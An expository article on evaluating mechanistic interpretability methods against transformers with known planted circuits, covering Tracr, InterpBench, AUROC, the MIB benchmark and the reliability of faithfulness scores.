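Interpretability researchers who build a network themselves know its mechanism, so they can measure how much of it a discovery method recovers. Numerical analysts do something similar when they test a new scheme on an equation whose exact solution they know. They halve the grid spacing, measure the error directly and check that it falls at the expected rate.

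### From a program to a set of weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of operation. One changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. The other selects positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It marks each "x" as 1 and every other token as 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. On the input "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

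Tracr converts the program into a graph of operations and lists the values each variable can take. It translates the marking step into an MLP and the averaging step into an attention head, and assigns them to layers. It then gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream and writes out the weight matrices. The network has two layers and a 14-dimensional residual stream, in which 12 dimensions hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer. The first layer's attention head and the second layer's MLP do nothing, and are included only because a transformer has to alternate attention and MLPs.

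Most of the weights in a compiled network are zero, very unlike those in a trained one. To make the networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" network still worked with six dimensions. A compressed network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The compiled network had stored each number's target position as a set of on-off values, while the compressed one seemed to store it as a single quantity, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

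### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train new transformers to follow the compiled ones. Their collection has 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one based on a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit. Training has three aims:

1. The network gives the right answers.
2. An interchange intervention on a component chosen for the circuit has the same effect as in the compiled network.
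3. An interchange intervention on any other component leaves the output unchanged.

Earlier work by Geiger and colleagues used the first two. Gupta and colleagues added the third because, without it, components outside the circuit took part in the computation. They trained their 16 main networks until all three held throughout a validation set.

The circuit for the "x" task, one of the 16, has two components, the first layer's MLP and one attention head in the second layer. Gupta and colleagues replaced the activation of each component in turn and counted how often the output changed by at least 0.05.

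| Replacement | The two circuit components | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| Value from another input | 100%, 100% | 0–9% |
| Average value | 71%, 80% | 0–9% |
| Zero | 72%, 97% | 0–43% |

The two circuit components rank first in every row of this table, so even a very simple discovery method recovers the circuit. This is partly because training pushed the first row's figures towards 100% and zero.

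The recovered circuit would nevertheless fail an ordinary faithfulness test. When Gupta and colleagues simultaneously replaced everything outside it with averages, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the right value. About 29% stayed within 0.1 and 84% within 0.25. The right value is a fraction between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.25 is large. On the 14 tasks whose output is a category instead of a number, the planted circuits scored between 63% and 100%.

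Gupta and colleagues attribute such failures to the unnatural states that arise when many components change together. The training may also be responsible, because it changed outside components one at a time and so did not prevent them from affecting the output in combination. When training 69 networks added later, the researchers changed a random half of the outside components together to make backups less likely.

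### Counting true and false positives

The true positive rate is the share of the planted circuit's edges that a discovery method keeps at a given cut-off, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Lowering the cut-off raises both. Plotting one against the other gives the ROC curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, equals

$$P(s_{\text{true}}>s_{\text{false}})+\tfrac12P(s_{\text{true}}=s_{\text{false}}),$$

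where $s_{\text{true}}$ and $s_{\text{false}}$ are the scores of a random edge inside the circuit and a random edge outside it. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets 0.5 on average.

A method with a high AUROC can still recover a poor circuit. If 20 of a network's 1,000 edges are in the circuit, an AUROC of 0.95 means that, on average, 49 edges outside the circuit rank above each edge in it. Most of the 20 top-ranked edges might therefore be wrong.

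On their 16 main networks, Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and two versions of subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over a network's nodes or edges. ACDC did best, but its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. Its lead over the edge version of subnetwork probing was significant but tiny. If one picks a random task for each method, ACDC scores higher about 54% of the time, below the 56% that Gupta and colleagues require for a small effect. EAP did badly, scoring lower than ACDC 91% of the time.

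EAP's result may be weak evidence of how it performs on other networks. EAP relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap worked. ACDC relies on the same kind of intervention that the training used.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest scores so far. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which takes a graph as its input, on 25 networks with known circuits and tested it on 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946. A second method, which they fitted to each network separately without using any correct circuits, reached 0.950. So learning from known circuits brought no clear advantage here, and the graph network may have learned patterns that come from the benchmark's training procedure and are absent from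 ordinary networks. Tan and colleagues call their results preliminary and limit their conclusions to networks like those in the benchmark.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods mainly on ordinary language models, where nobody knows the right circuit. They measure how quickly a method's circuits come to match the model as they grow. Let $C_k$ be a circuit containing a fraction $k$ of the edges, and let $f(C_k)$ be the share of the model's logit difference that it recovers, with zero set at the value when everything is ablated. The circuit-model distance is

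$$\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1\lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk ,$$

estimated from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. Lower is better. The measure gives little weight to small circuits: a method that recovered nothing below 5% of the edges and everything above would score a respectable 0.05.

Mueller and colleagues also report AUROC for one small network trained to contain a known version of the name circuit. The table lists this score next to the distance for GPT-2 small on the name task.

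| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacing with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacing with values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |

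Exact patching came closest to the behaviour of GPT-2 small but was the worst at recovering the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing edges separately misses their joint effects. But too few examples would normally pull a score towards 0.5, and reversing this ranking would score 0.72, so the error may be more systematic. The columns show that a method's rank on faithfulness is a poor guide to its rank on recovery, although they can't establish a general conflict between the two, because they describe different networks and the first column covers only one.

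Another part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a proposed variable in a model's activations. Distributed alignment search did best overall, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. Distributed alignment search reached an average interchange-intervention accuracy of 77% in Llama-3.1-8B for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, and 54% for the carried one in addition. Mueller and colleagues point out that the model may have no such variable, in which case a low score is correct. Without a known answer, we can't tell whether a low score means that the method is weak or that the hypothesis is false.

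### When the score prefers a damaged circuit

Researchers can also use known circuits to test the faithfulness score itself. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took ten networks from InterpBench and damaged their circuits by swapping some correct edges for the same number of wrong ones. They ranked the circuits by how closely each one's output probabilities matched its network's. Then they checked, on new prompts, how often each circuit gave its network's answer when signals from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit.

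The planted circuits matched the network's answers 97–100% of the time. When the faithfulness score also used signals from other prompts, it rarely favoured the worse circuit in comparisons between a planted circuit and a damaged one. When it did, that circuit's match rate was less than half a percentage point lower on average. When the score used zeros instead, it could fail badly. On a task that swaps neighbouring elements of a list, it favoured the worse circuit in 72% of these comparisons, and that circuit's match rate was 61 percentage points lower on average.

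The results from zeroing signals generalize less than they appear to, because these networks were trained to handle swapped signals but not zeroed ones. Comparisons between two damaged circuits are more relevant to a real search, which seldom has the right circuit among its candidates. Even when signals were replaced with ones from other prompts, the worse circuit scored better in 0.7–16.3% of those pairs, depending on the task. For circuits that ACDC, EAP and similar methods found in pretrained language models, the figure was 13.2–24.4%.

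Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong preference to the altered signals that the remaining components receive. In 96 of 100 selected cases where the preference persisted, restoring some of the original signals reversed it. But their standard for which circuit is better also depends on replacing signals, so it measures behaviour under one kind of intervention rather than overlap with the planted mechanism.

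### The missing convergence curve

Researchers could observe convergence by running a discovery method on a planted circuit with 10, 100 and then 1,000 prompts, and plotting the recovery score each time. The method would be converging to the planted mechanism if the curve rose to 1, and to something else if it levelled off at 0.73. The results above include no such curve, although these networks are small enough that producing one would take little compute.

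Curves plotted against circuit size are more readily available but harder to interpret. *S^3martCirc* (2026) plots the share of Wang and colleagues' circuit that several methods recover with 50, 100, 150 and 200 nodes. Wang and colleagues found that circuit by hand, and it is incomplete by their own tests. The share recovered also can't fall as a method adds nodes from the same ranking, and even a random ranking would recover the whole circuit once enough nodes were included.

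An ROC curve corrects for this by also counting false positives. But a circuit that keeps growing eventually includes the whole network, so the method also needs a rule for when to stop if recovery is to converge. AUROC doesn't test this rule because it averages over all cut-offs.

### From planted circuits to trained networks

Gupta and colleagues' training method largely overcomes the usual objection to compiled networks, that their weights look nothing like trained ones. For the "x" task, they measured how far the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix diverged from that of an ordinarily trained network. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for theirs.

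A network with realistic weights can still have an unrealistic mechanism. In GPT-2 small, patching one component of Wang and colleagues' circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, and some components outside the circuit had a larger effect than some inside it. In the network trained to contain a simplified version of the circuit, patching a circuit component changed the answer at least 48% of the time, and patching any other component almost never did. The planted circuit stands out much more clearly, probably because the training removes the redundancy that makes real circuits hard to separate from the rest of the network. Each network trained this way also performs only one task.

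A second objection is that training a network to match one description doesn't rule out others. In the "x" network, the MLP could instead mark the tokens that are not "x", and the head could subtract their fraction from 1. Both descriptions predict the same result for every swap. This doesn't affect a score over edges, because both descriptions involve the same components, and the third training aim makes a circuit elsewhere unlikely. The objection matters when researchers score what the components compute. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds labels for these computations to InterpBench to test explanations written by AI agents, and a fair marking scheme would have to accept every equivalent description.

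The answer key may also be wrong about where the mechanism is. Setting one attention head outside the "x" circuit to zero changes 42% of outputs. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many such components contribute nearly the same amount on every input. Whether including this head is a mistake depends on whether a constant contribution counts as part of the mechanism.

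Even if a method recovered every planted circuit, that would calibrate the method but not certify its findings on other networks. Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar", and Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Suppose a method recovered the circuit exactly in all 16 of the main networks. If these were a random sample of networks built in the same way, its failure rate on such networks could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. The 16 successes give no bound on its failure rate for language models trained in the ordinary way, because those models do not come from the population sampled.
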